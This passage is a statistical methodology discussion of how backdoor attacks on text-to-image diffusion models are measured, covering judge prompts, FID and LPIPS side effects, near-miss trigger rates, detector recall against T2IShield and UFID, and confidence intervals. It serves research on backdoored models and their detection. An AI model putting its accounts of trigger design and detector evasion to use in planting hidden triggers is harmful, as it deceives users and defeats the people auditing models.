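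The wording can also assume too much, as when a question about whether the people are touching the animal presupposes that the picture contains both. If the backdoor has removed the boy, the right answer is "no", but the phrasing makes the judge more likely to answer as if he were there. It would be safer to ask first whether there is a person, then whether there is an animal, and only then whether they are touching.

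Researchers can also check the judge with opposite questions, such as asking whether a picture is black and white and then, in a separate request, whether it is in colour. If both answers are "yes", a person should look at the picture. Another check is to ask about objects that are certainly absent, because every "yes" is then an error.

Asking the judge to list what it sees avoids suggesting the target, but pictures usually contain things that the prompt did not mention, and the judge may also list things that are not there. In one of *BlackMirror*'s examples, the judge listed a tree that was not in the prompt. The detector therefore also checks whether an unexpected object keeps appearing when the prompt changes.

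### Small targets and repeated votes

A judge, like a captioning model, may miss a small target such as a logo on a cup, and repeating the request does not necessarily help. *BlackMirror* keeps an object only if it appears in at least half of the lists, on the grounds that a backdoor's changes are usually easy to see. This rule can discard a small target that the judge lists only occasionally.

The table shows how often an object would pass if the judge made five lists with independent errors and the object had to appear in at least three of them.

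| Chance of appearing in one list | Chance of passing the vote |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

The vote removes most objects that the judge lists only occasionally, whether they are hallucinated or real but small. A logo that appears in one list in five would rarely appear in the results. In practice the errors are probably not independent, because every list comes from the same model and the same picture. A logo too small for the model to detect will be missing from every list, however many there are.

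Direct questions are better for small targets, particularly if the judge is also given a reference picture, as GPT-4o was when Jang and colleagues checked their logo detector. Patches should be judged the same way, since a description such as "a small square with a face in it" could fit many different marks. An enlarged crop of the area where the patch should appear would also help, as long as the judge is given the same crop from the clean model's pictures.

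### One mistake counted twice

In the example of the dog on the bench, the missing bench produced two "no" answers, one to whether there was a bench and one to whether it was wooden. If the prompt had asked for an old, green, wooden bench, the same fault would have produced four. The preservation rate therefore depends partly on how many adjectives describe the missing object.

Asking about the material only if the bench is present solves this problem. Without the question about the dog's colour, the first triggered picture keeps four details out of four, and the second keeps two out of three. The preservation rate rises from 75 to 86 per cent, although the pictures are the same. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, so papers should report which rule they used. They should also report whether they pool all the answers or first calculate a rate for each picture, because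 pooling gives long prompts more weight.

Related answers also make a result look more precise than it is. If a study asks six questions about each of 1,000 pictures, it has 6,000 answers, but a badly garbled picture may fail all six at once. A standard approximation for the number of independent answers is

effective number = (pictures × m) ÷ [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

where m is the number of questions per picture and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same picture. With a correlation of 0.5, the 6,000 answers are worth only about 1,700 independent ones, and the margin of error is almost twice as large as a simple calculation would suggest. Treating each picture as one unit in the analysis avoids the mistake without any need to estimate ρ.

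### When the judge changes

BLIP's weights are public, so a researcher can keep a copy and run the same judge years later. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are commercial services, which their owners can update or withdraw. A new version might detect more small logos or classify fewer images as "black and white", which would change an attack's measured success rate even if the images stayed the same.

EvilEdit succeeded in 61.1 per cent of pictures in Lin and colleagues' benchmark, judged by GPT-4o, and in 98.3 per cent in Lyu and colleagues' tests, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both used Stable Diffusion 1.5, but their targets and prompts differed, so the two rates alone don't show how much of the gap is due to the judge.

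If the original judge is no longer available, a researcher who has kept the pictures can give them to its replacement with the same questions and compare the answers one by one. The benchmark's release makes this easier by including GPT-4o's evaluation logs for each attack. A log is most useful if it also records the judge's dated version, the full wording of the questions, the size of the submitted pictures and the sampling settings, since a change in any of these could alter an answer.

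## Measures of side effects: clean prompts, near-miss triggers and detectability

An effective backdoor must not affect the model's response to prompts without the trigger, including those that closely resemble it. The success rate doesn't measure this. A model that drew a cat for every prompt would have a perfect success rate for the target "cat" under any judge, but it would not have a useful backdoor, because the trigger would make no difference and the first user would notice. Many papers also report how often an automatic detector catches the triggered prompts.

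### FID and what it compares

The most common measure of damage to clean prompts is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A program passes a set of real photographs and a set of generated pictures through Inception, an image-recognition network that turns each picture into 2,048 numbers called features. It then compares the two sets of features:

FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

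Here μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated pictures, Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. FID therefore rises if the generated pictures differ from the real ones on average, or if they are more or less varied than the real ones.

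The FID formula doesn't include the prompts, so a backdoored model could draw bicycles when asked for coffee, and coffee when asked for bicycles, and still have the same FID. FID measures each model's distance from the photographs separately, and the damage is the difference between the backdoored model's distance and the clean model's. A low FID doesn't necessarily mean good pictures. In the tests in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, clean SDXL had an FID of 29.79, while clean Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller model, had a lower FID of 24.49.

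### Why FIDs from different papers don't compare

The original Rickrolling experiments gave an FID of 17.05 for clean Stable Diffusion 1.4, while those of Zhai and colleagues gave 12.97. Both used 10,000 captions from the MS-COCO validation set. The model had no backdoor in either case, so the gap of about four points must come from the measurement. The Rickrolling experiments used all 40,504 validation photographs as the reference set and computed FID with the clean-fid library. Zhai and colleagues do not state their reference set or library.

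In their benchmark, Lin and colleagues report an FID of 17.95 for BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor, while Zhai and colleagues had reported 12.75. Lin and colleagues used the same captions and list clean-fid among their libraries. They attacked version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion instead of 1.4, but their scores are close to those from Rickrolling, so the software or the reference photographs probably explain most of the gap.

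FID also tends to be higher when it is computed from fewer pictures. Even if a generator's pictures were indistinguishable from photographs, finite samples of the two would have slightly different averages, and FID squares that difference, so it can only add to the score. For n generated pictures, sampling error in the average adds Tr(Σ_g) ÷ n, and errors in the covariance also raise the score. Halving the number of pictures roughly doubles this bias. The semantic-level study used 5,000 captions instead of 10,000, which may be one reason its scores are mostly around 24.

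Kernel Inception Distance, a common alternative, avoids this problem. It averages a similarity function over pairs of pictures, and its expected value does not depend on the number of pictures. It is still noisy with small samples, and it still does not take the prompts into account.

Similar FID scores can indicate different amounts of damage in different papers. Zhai and colleagues also ran prompts through ONION, a filter that deletes words. At its middle setting, it raised the FID from 13.00 to 17.69, which is serious damage on their scale. In the Rickrolling experiments, the standard backdoor has about the same score, 17.54, but barely harms clean prompts.

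### Are BadT2I's changes larger than noise?

When a paper compares two models, the bias mostly cancels because both generate the same number of pictures, but random noise cancels less completely. Zhai and colleagues report changes in FID between −0.22 and +0.47 for eight backdoors and conclude that the models remain useful. They also suggest that object backdoors, which had the two lowest scores, disturb the model least.

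The semantic-level study repeated its attack with six seeds, which gives a rough estimate of the noise. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the FID ranged from 23.44 to 23.87, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The difference between two independent scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so chance alone would produce a gap of 0.45 or more only about one time in twenty. Seven of the eight changes are smaller than that, and the largest is barely above it. Zhai and colleagues used twice as many pictures, which should lower this limit to perhaps 0.3, and the two largest increases (0.33 and 0.47, both for patches) would then be somewhat above it. The evidence that patches do slight damage is suggestive at best, and the evidence for ranking object backdoors above styles is even weaker.

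Retraining can change the FID even without a backdoor. In the Rickrolling experiments, encoders trained with a backdoor weight of zero had an FID of 17.68, compared with 17.05 for the untouched model and 17.54 for the standard backdoor. That increase from retraining alone was larger than any of BadT2I's changes in FID. Comparing a backdoored model with the untouched one therefore can't separate the backdoor's effect from that of retraining. A clean model that has had the same amount of training is a fairer control.

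FID can improve while a model gets worse. With 50 times the standard backdoor weight, the Rickrolling encoder's FID was 16.39, better than the clean model's, although its accuracy at classifying photographs had fallen from 69.82 to 65.77 per cent. At 100 times the standard weight, the FID jumped to 140.91. FID therefore reliably detects a collapse, but a change of less than a point is poor evidence that a model has got better or worse.

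### LPIPS and the benign CLIP score

LPIPS compares the two models directly. Both generate a picture from the same clean prompt and the same starting noise, and a neural network then measures how different the two pictures look:

LPIPS(x, y) = Σ_l (1/n_l) · Σ_p |w_l ⊙ (f_lp(x) − f_lp(y))|²

Here f_lp(x) is the network's normalised response to picture x in layer l at position p, n_l is the number of positions in that layer, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weights w_l come from training on people's judgments of which pictures look alike, and identical pictures score 0.

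The benign CLIP score checks the picture against its prompt:

benign CLIP score = cos(CLIP(picture from a clean prompt), CLIP(that prompt))

This is Lin and colleagues' definition, and papers usually report the value multiplied by 100. It resembles the change in utility that Vice and colleagues measured for branded pictures, but they used CLIP's probabilities.

Lin and colleagues applied all of these measures to five attacks that replace a dog with a cat. Two of the attacks use personalization, which teaches a generator a new subject from a few pictures. One uses textual inversion, which adds a single new token, and the other uses DreamBooth, which retrains the generator's weights.

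| Attack | FID | LPIPS | Benign CLIP score | Clean accuracy, GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 18.44 | 0.0055 | 27.36 | 84.27 |
| Rickrolling | 19.25 | 0.1745 | 27.02 | 83.41 |
| EvilEdit | 17.67 | 0.1783 | 27.32 | 83.01 |
| BadT2I | 17.95 | 0.2133 | 27.30 | 83.94 |
| DreamBooth | 38.25 | 0.5877 | 24.37 | 70.87 |

The benchmark has no row for the clean model, but textual inversion is a good substitute. Its LPIPS is almost zero, so its pictures from clean prompts are practically the same as the clean model's. Its FID of 18.44 and CLIP score of 27.36 are therefore reasonable estimates for the clean model.

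Compared with that row, the three attacks in the middle changed the pictures without making them clearly worse. An LPIPS near 0.2 means that a user who reran an old prompt with the old seed would get a somewhat different picture, but the CLIP scores are within 0.34 of the first row, and two of the three FIDs are slightly better. DreamBooth does badly on every measure, and damage that large would show up whichever one a paper reported.

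VillanDiffusion's result in the semantic-level study is stranger. Its LPIPS was 0.67, but its FID and CLIP score (24.48 and 26.45) were almost identical to the clean model's (24.49 and 26.44). The backdoored model may draw quite different pictures that are just as good, or the two models may have accidentally started from different noise. To tell these apart, a researcher could calculate LPIPS between two of the clean model's pictures, made from the same prompt with different seeds. If that also came to about 0.67, it would be worth checking whether the clean and backdoored models had started from the same noise.

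LPIPS also levels off once two pictures have little in common, so it can't distinguish a different but good picture from a useless one. In the benchmark, BiBadDiff's patch attack had an LPIPS of 0.5375, lower than DreamBooth's, but its FID was 105.20 and it had ruined the generator's ability to follow prompts.

LPIPS is easier to compare across studies than FID, though, because it measures the backdoored model's images against the clean model's. The benchmark and the semantic-level study both tested Rickrolling, EvilEdit and BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their LPIPS values for each attack agree to within 0.02, and their benign CLIP scores to within about half a point, but their FIDs differ by 5.6 to 6.5 points.

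All three measures are averages over a large set of prompts, so rare failures barely change them. Suppose a backdoor activates by mistake on 1 per cent of clean prompts, and each of those pictures has an LPIPS of 0.7. The average LPIPS rises by only 0.007. If CLIP similarity falls by 15 points on those pictures, the benign CLIP score drops by 0.15. Nobody could detect the fault from a table of averages, even though a user who asked for a bicycle and got a cat would consider it serious.

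### Prompts that almost contain the trigger

Mistaken activations are most likely on prompts that resemble the trigger, so it makes sense to test those separately. The false trigger rate is

false trigger rate = (near-miss prompts that produce the target) ÷ (all near-miss prompts tested)

Zhai and colleagues ran an early test of near-miss triggers. Most of their triggers were invisible characters, which nobody types by accident, but they also tried the phrase "I love diffusion", with a patch as the target. After ordinary backdoor training, the patch also appeared when a prompt contained only some of the phrase's words. After they changed the training, the patch appeared only when the whole phrase was at the beginning of the prompt. They show example pictures but give no rate, so the test shows that training can reduce the problem but not by how much.

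The semantic-level study does report rates. Its attack, SemBD, uses a meaning as its trigger instead of a fixed string of characters. One trigger is the scene of a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, and any sentence that describes the scene should activate the backdoor. All 100 paraphrases in the main test activated it on Stable Diffusion 1.5. False activations are a serious risk with such a trigger because no sharp line separates a paraphrase from a slightly different scene.

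To limit false triggers, SemBD's training includes fragments of the trigger sentence, on which the model has to behave normally. Without these fragments, the false trigger rate was 77.78 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.85 per cent on SDXL. With them, the rates fell to 3.04 and 5.72 per cent. However, the test prompts came from the same kind of fragments used in training. A second test used newly written prompts, 100 of each type, and gave worse results.

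| What the prompt leaves out or changes | Example | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (%) | SDXL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0 | 37.8 |
| The chase | "In the yard, this cat is with the butterfly" | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| The butterfly | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| The yard | "That kitty quickly pursued the butterfly" | 17.8 | 30.0 |
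| Two of these | "The cat is in the yard" | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| One element swapped | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Everything | "A red and white jet flying with some white clouds" | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The headline rate of 3.04 per cent is therefore a poor guide to prompts that describe a cat and a butterfly without mentioning a yard. The 17.8 per cent figure is based on 100 prompts, so its margin of error is roughly 7 or 8 points, but even the bottom of that range is well above 3 per cent.

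*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* concludes that prompts less similar to the trigger generally have lower false trigger rates. This holds for the most and least similar prompts, but similarity does not reliably predict the rate for prompts in between. On SDXL, prompts without the cat and prompts with one element swapped had the same average CLIP similarity to the full trigger (0.91), but their false trigger rates were 37.8 and 8.0 per cent respectively. A paper that tested only one kind of near miss could therefore report a very different rate depending on which kind it chose.

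The importance of a near-miss activation rate depends on how often people write near-miss prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 describes a cat chasing a butterfly somewhere other than a yard, a rate of 17.8 per cent means one mistaken activation in about 56,000 prompts. Near misses would be far more common for a trigger built around coffee. Evaluators should also run the near-miss prompts on the clean model, since it may generate some targets without a backdoor. This comparison matters little for a target as unlikely as an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, but it would matter for a brand of coffee.

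A false trigger rate of zero doesn't rule out the drift that Chen and Zhu found in text encoders, because drift can spoil the images for a prompt close to the target without the target ever appearing.

### What a detection success rate describes

The detection success rate is another name for a detector's recall, the share of triggered prompts that it flags.

A detection rate always depends on both the attack and the detector, as the semantic-level study's results show. Papers on attacks often present a low rate as a property of the attack, which they call stealthiness. The study tested NaviT2I, both of *T2IShield*'s measures and a detector called UFID.

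*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that examines only the finished pictures. It adds random phrases such as "Iron Man" to the prompt, generates a picture from each version, and calculates the average similarity between the pictures. If the pictures stay alike despite the added phrases, the detector flags the original prompt. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when the backdoor produces pictures as varied as normal ones.

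| Attack | NaviT2I (%) | UFID (%) | T2IShield, attention maps alike (%) | T2IShield, covariance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 9.76 | 18.65 | 11.41 | 5.39 |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.00 | 85.76 | 96.70 | 68.51 |
| Rickrolling | 68.60 | 67.50 | 83.67 | 69.85 |
| Personalization | 100 | 28.50 | 36.40 | 27.90 |
| BadT2I | 96.00 | 46.50 | 13.60 | 7.40 |
| EvilEdit | 22.19 | 37.00 | 35.20 | 10.80 |
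| IBA | 82.95 | 25.70 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| SemBD | 12.00 | 20.05 | 25.80 | 2.00 |

The covariance measure detects almost none of BadT2I's triggered prompts, but NaviT2I detects nearly all of them, so how stealthy the attack appears depends on the detector. The clean model has no backdoor, so its values are best read as false alarms and serve as a baseline. NaviT2I flags 12.00 per cent of SemBD's triggered prompts and 9.76 per cent of prompts to a clean model, so it has practically no ability to detect SemBD.

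Detectability depends on the target as well as the trigger. SemBD's targets contain several objects, such as an astronaut, a horse and a backpack, which keeps the attention maps of different words distinct. With a single-object target, T2IShield's two detection rates for SemBD rose from 25.80 and 2.00 per cent to 100 and 98.0 per cent, while UFID's fell slightly, to 15.7 per cent.

A high rate can be just as misleading, because a detector that flagged every prompt would score 100 per cent. The study also reports accuracy on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, from which a reader can work out the false alarms:

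false alarm rate = 1 + detection success rate − 2 × accuracy

For IBA, NaviT2I had a detection success rate of 82.95 per cent but an accuracy of only 49.5 per cent. If both figures describe the same triggered prompts, NaviT2I also flagged about 84 per cent of the clean ones, so it distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones no better than chance.

False alarms depend on the detector's threshold. Li and colleagues set theirs from clean prompts alone, at

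threshold = μ + m · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean prompts' anomaly scores and m is a number the researcher chooses. The next table is a calculation for an imaginary attack, whose triggered prompts score two standard deviations higher than clean ones on average, with both sets of scores following a normal distribution of the same width.

| m | False alarms (%) | Detection success rate (%) |
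|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 84 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 16 |

The attack, the detector and the AUC of 92 per cent are the same in every row. Researchers could therefore pick one row to show that a defence is strong or another to show that an attack is stealthy.

Such differences may explain why results for the same attack and detector often disagree. Guan and colleagues found that UFID caught between 72 and 77 per cent of triggered prompts for a personalization attack, whereas the semantic-level study found 28.5 per cent. The two used different versions of Stable Diffusion, different prompts and probably different thresholds. Each team also had an interest in its own result, since Guan and colleagues were presenting the detector and the semantic-level study was presenting an attack meant to evade it.

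Detection rates can vary widely with the random seed, even within one study. Over SemBD's six seeds, the detection success rate of *T2IShield*'s first measure ranged from 12.00 to 36.40 per cent, while the attack's success rate never fell below 99.8 per cent. A single-seed figure such as 25.80 per cent could easily have been half as large or noticeably larger, so a ten-point difference between two attacks, each tested with one seed, is weak evidence that either is harder to detect.

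## Separating the backdoor's effect from normal variation

A backdoored model may produce its target more often than a clean one for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The seeds may happen to yield more target images, or the judge may mistake something else for the target. A good control keeps one of these causes the same for both models or lets a researcher measure it separately.

| Source of variation | Example | Control |
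|---|---|---|
| Seed | Some starting noise produces grey pictures | Give both models the same seeds |
| Prompt wording | A café invites a branded cup more than a desk does | Use many prompts, the same ones for both models |
| Sampler settings | A higher guidance scale amplifies the whole prompt, including the trigger | Fix the sampler, the number of steps, the guidance scale and the picture size |
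| The trigger's ordinary meaning | "Coffee" sometimes leads a clean model to draw a Starbucks cup | Give the clean model the triggered prompts |
| Fine-tuning | New training pictures change how the model draws faces or light | Fine-tune a copy of the clean model on harmless pictures |
| Judge error | A judge takes a green cup sleeve for a logo | Test the judge on pictures that people have checked |

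Some samplers add fresh random noise at every denoising step, so the seed has to determine that noise too. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* by using a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise after the start. They used the same seeds, number of steps (50) and guidance scale (7.5) before and after altering the model.

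A trigger made of ordinary words can have a large effect without any backdoor. In *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors that activate when a prompt contains two such words. One used "Chinese" and "eating" to make people look old. Clean SDXL produced old-looking people in 12.2 per cent of pictures from general prompts, but in 43.9 per cent when both words were present. The backdoored model's rate was 68.8 per cent, so the backdoor added at most about 25 percentage points.

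Fine-tuning needs its own control because it changes more than the attacker intends. Naseh and colleagues trained on pictures from Midjourney and warn that this may shift a model's output towards Midjourney's general look. A suitable control would be a copy of the clean model, trained for the same length of time on the same number of Midjourney pictures of the same subjects, but without the target. If that copy also starts to draw more old people, the training pictures caused the change. Struppek and colleagues trained encoders with a backdoor weight of zero, which are a control of this kind.

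### Base rates, ratios and differences

Vice and colleagues report each success rate with its ratio to the clean model's rate. Dividing the success rate by this ratio gives the clean model's rate, which is about 0.143 for Stable Diffusion, 0.167 for Kandinsky and 0.220 for DeepFloyd-IF. CLIP therefore labelled more than one in five images from the clean DeepFloyd-IF model as branded.

Two of the attacks have almost the same success rate, but they started from different base rates.

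| Attack | ASR | Base rate | Ratio | Difference | Share of the available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder, Stable Diffusion | 0.879 | 0.143 | 6.15 | 0.736 | 86% |
| Tokenizer, DeepFloyd-IF | 0.875 | 0.220 | 3.98 | 0.655 | 84% |

The last column divides the difference by the largest difference possible:

share of the available room = (ASR − base rate) ÷ (1 − base rate)

This measure is the share of otherwise unbranded pictures that the backdoor turns into branded ones, assuming it never removes a logo that the clean model would have drawn. By this measure, the attacks are almost equally strong. The ratio makes the first look 50% stronger, mainly because clean Stable Diffusion draws fewer brands.

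Ratios become erratic when the base rate is close to zero. Naseh and colleagues used a top hat as the target with several pairs of trigger words. With "president" and "writing", the rate of top hats rose from 3.57 to 80.67 per cent, a ratio of 23. With "Chinese" and "writing", it rose from 0.23 to 43.70 per cent, a ratio of 190. The second backdoor is clearly weaker, and a few more hats in the clean model's pictures would have halved its ratio. The difference in percentage points is a safer main result, if the paper also gives both rates.

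In the preprint by Vice and colleagues, the multiple of 2.30 for the tokenizer attack on Stable Diffusion is probably a relative increase in a column of ratios. The attack's success rate is 0.472. If 2.30 is a ratio, the base rate is 0.205, but the text-encoder attack on the same generator implies a base rate of 0.143. If 2.30 is a relative increase, the new rate is 3.30 times the base rate, and 0.472 ÷ 3.30 is also 0.143. The multiples for CLIP's confidence also imply a single baseline for all three Stable Diffusion attacks. Ratios and relative increases are easy to confuse. For example, Vice and colleagues' code page lists an increase of up to 515 per cent, which is the same result as a ratio of 6.15. Anyone who quotes the 2.30 should first check it against the 2024 journal version.

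### The difference of differences

Comparing the two models on triggered prompts removes the effect of the trigger's ordinary meaning. It does not remove a general shift that fine-tuning causes on all prompts. A comparison of all four cells can remove both:

D = (B_triggered − B_clean) − (C_triggered − C_clean)

Here B is the backdoored model's rate of showing the target, C is the clean model's rate, and the subscripts give the kind of prompt. Suppose the trigger is an odd character, the target is black-and-white photography, and the rates are as follows.

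| | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Backdoored model | 6% | 81% | 75 points |

The difference of differences is 75 − 3 = 72 points. The gap between the models on triggered prompts alone is 76 points, but 4 of those points also appear on prompts without the trigger, so they reflect a general drift towards black and white.

This calculation assumes that the drift adds the same number of points to both kinds of prompt, but the drift might multiply the rates instead. It tripled the rate on clean prompts. If it also tripled the clean model's 5 per cent rate on triggered prompts, that rate would rise to 15 per cent, leaving 66 points for the trigger. When the two assumptions give very different answers, a comparison with a clean model that has had harmless fine-tuning is more reliable than either, because it measures the drift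 on the triggered prompts themselves.

The method works poorly when the trigger is an ordinary word needed to describe the scene. Naseh and colleagues report enough figures to try the method. In one of their backdoors for Stable Diffusion 2, the words "doctor" and "reading" together should produce a doctor with dark skin.

| | Neither word (%) | One of the words (%) | Both words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
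| Clean model | 7.3 | 13.2 | 18.2 |
| Backdoored model | 7.7 | 32.6 | 80.8 |

With the first column as the clean prompts, D is 62.2 points, so the second subtraction takes only 0.4 points off the simple gap of 62.6. The model could still have drifted, because many of the general prompts presumably describe scenes without people. On those prompts, a model would score close to zero even if it had started to draw everyone with darker skin.

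Using the middle column instead lowers D to 43.2 points. These prompts are closer to the triggered ones, but the backdoor is already partly active on them, so the subtraction removes some of the effect that D should measure. Synonyms make this problem worse. When Naseh and colleagues replaced "doctor" with "physician", the backdoored model still produced the target in 77.0 per cent of pictures. When they replaced "reading" with "studying", the rate was 79.0 per cent. Using either as the clean prompt would make a strong backdoor appear to have little effect.

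For such triggers, a better measure is the simple gap between the backdoored model and a harmlessly fine-tuned control on identical triggered prompts. For a coffee backdoor, for instance, the control should be a model trained on pictures of unbranded coffee.

### Intervals for a single rate

Even with every control in place, another set of seeds would give a slightly different rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval works well for success rates, including those close to 0 or 100 per cent:

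[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of pictures, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval.

When Vice and colleagues tested nonsense triggers such as "C47", the attack succeeded on 87.02 per cent of 1,600 pictures, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 85.3 to 88.6 per cent. A test with 90 successes in 100 pictures would have a higher rate but a wider interval, from 82.6 to 94.5 per cent. The intervals overlap so much that the higher rate is not good evidence of a stronger attack.

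If all 100 pictures show the target, the lower end of the interval is 96.3 per cent. A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width here, as if every future picture were certain to show the target.

### Many seeds are no substitute for many prompts

These intervals assume that every picture is an independent test of the attack, but pictures from the same prompt are not independent, because some wordings suit the target better than others. Naseh and colleagues tested each of their backdoors in two ways. They first generated 1,000 pictures from a single short prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor reading a book". They then used 300 short, medium and long prompts with 20 seeds each, 6,000 pictures in total, and gave the same prompts to the clean model. They used the language model LLaVA to judge the pictures.

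| Trigger words | Target | One prompt (%) | 300 prompts (%) | Clean model, 300 prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald man in a red tie | 88.6 | 64.6 | 12.0 |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 100 | 68.8 | 43.9 |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | 99.4 | 68.5 | 8.6 |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 100 | 50.2 | 13.5 |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 100 | 80.8 | 18.2 |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 74.3 | 47.4 | 6.9 |

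The average success rate falls from 94 per cent with one prompt to 63 per cent with 300. For the yellow wall, 1,000 successes in 1,000 pictures from one prompt give a confidence interval that starts at 99.6 per cent, but the rate over varied prompts was about half that. The interval is correct for that prompt but almost useless for predicting the rate on others.

The 6,000 pictures in the larger test are also not fully independent, because each prompt produced several of them. The approximation for several questions about one picture applies here too. With 20 pictures per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the effective number of independent pictures is 6,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 900. This increases the margin of error for the dark-skinned doctor from 1.0 to 2.6 points. With 1,500 prompts and four seeds each, the effective number would be almost 3,200 for the same amount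 of computing.

Resampling by prompt avoids having to guess the correlation between pictures from the same prompt. A program draws 300 prompts at random from the original 300, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the pictures from each chosen prompt, for both models, and recalculates the difference between the models' rates. After several thousand repetitions, the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the differences is the 95 per cent confidence interval. Drawing individual pictures instead would treat the 20 pictures from each prompt as unrelated and make the interval too narrow.

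### Pairing pictures by seed

Shared seeds make it easier to detect a small difference between two models, because each picture from one model can be compared with a picture from the other that started from the same noise. Suppose a researcher tests two versions of a backdoor on 1,000 prompts, with one shared seed per prompt. Version A succeeds in 800 pictures and version B in 770.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
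|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 740 | 60 |
| A fails | 30 | 170 |

Only the 90 pairs with different outcomes provide evidence about which version is better. If the versions were equally good, those pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

z = (60 − 30) ÷ √(60 + 30) = 3.16

Chance alone would produce a value that large in fewer than 2 of 1,000 tests. Ignoring the pairing would give z = 1.63, a value that chance alone would reach about one time in ten. Both analyses use the same pictures and success rates, but the paired one removes the variation between easy and hard prompts.

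The benefit of pairing depends on how similar the paired images are. If the two versions generate completely different images from the same noise, and one version's success on a prompt is unrelated to the other's, about 340 pairs will disagree instead of 90, and the paired test will be no more sensitive than the unpaired one. The same seed also produces unrelated noise in different generators, such as Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd-IF, so the two attacks with success rates of 0.879 and 0.875 could share prompts but not starting noise. If each prompt has several seeds, the researcher should resample the paired differences by prompt instead of using McNemar's test.

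### Training the backdoor more than once

An interval based on pictures from one backdoored model applies only to that model. Planting the same backdoor again with the training examples in a different order gives a slightly different model, which may have a different success rate.

Two experiments by Vice and colleagues suggest how much results might vary between experiments. Both altered Stable Diffusion's denoising network over 10,000 epochs, but the classification success rate was 75.7 per cent in the main test and 60.3 per cent in a study of training time. The second figure probably comes from 300 pictures, since all the rates in that study are multiples of 1/300. Its margin of error would then be about 6 points, too small to explain the 15-point gap. Different prompts or a separate training run could account for the rest. For the text-encoder attack, the corresponding figures were 87.9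 and 84.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Suppose five trainings of one backdoor give success rates of 82, 86, 87, 89 and 91 per cent. The mean is 87 per cent and the standard deviation is 3.4 points. The standard error of the mean is 3.4 ÷ √5, or 1.5 points. With only five values, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, from about 83 to 91 per cent. A single model tested on 1,600 pictures would have an interval less than half as wide, but only because it leaves out the variation between trainings, which can't be measured by generating more pictures from that model.

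Testing whether one downloaded model is dangerous requires only that model, but showing that one attack method is better than another requires training several models with each. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of models, but mostly to vary the settings, and their tables list a single rate for each combination of settings.

### Correcting for the judge

A judge's mistakes shift every rate, including the base rate, and the correction for classifiers works for any judge. Its usual form uses sensitivity, Se, the share of pictures with the target that the judge recognises, and specificity, Sp, the share of pictures without it that the judge correctly rejects. The true rate p then follows from the measured rate r:

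p = (r + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

We can apply this to a multimodal judge using figures from Naseh and colleagues. For two of their targets, they compared LLaVA's verdicts with a person's on 500 pictures. They report the two success rates and how often the verdicts matched, which is enough to work out the counts.

| Target | Both yes | Only the person | Only LLaVA | Both no | Sensitivity | Specificity |
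|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | 435 | 10 | 2 | 53 | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| Top hat | 343 | 24 | 24 | 109 | 93.5% | 82.0% |

LLaVA's count and the person's count both gave a success rate of 73.4 per cent for the top hat. The rates matched because LLaVA missed 24 hats and counted 24 that were not there, so its errors happened to cancel. They would not cancel in a set of pictures with fewer hats.

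If the person's verdicts are taken as correct, correcting for the judge's errors raises the rate for dark skin from 80.8 to 82.0 per cent in the backdoored model and lowers it from 18.2 to 15.5 per cent in the clean one. The difference between the models grows from 62.6 to 66.5 points, and the ratio changes proportionally more, from 4.4 to 5.3. When the judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured difference is the true one multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, here 0.94. These errors therefore make a backdoor's effect look smaller, as long as the judge is better than guessing.

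The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's errors. LLaVA's specificity for dark skin was estimated from just 55 pictures, and the 95 per cent interval for its false positive rate runs from 1 to 12 per cent. Over that range, the clean model's true rate could be from 7 to 18 per cent, while the backdoored model's would stay between 80 and 83 per cent.

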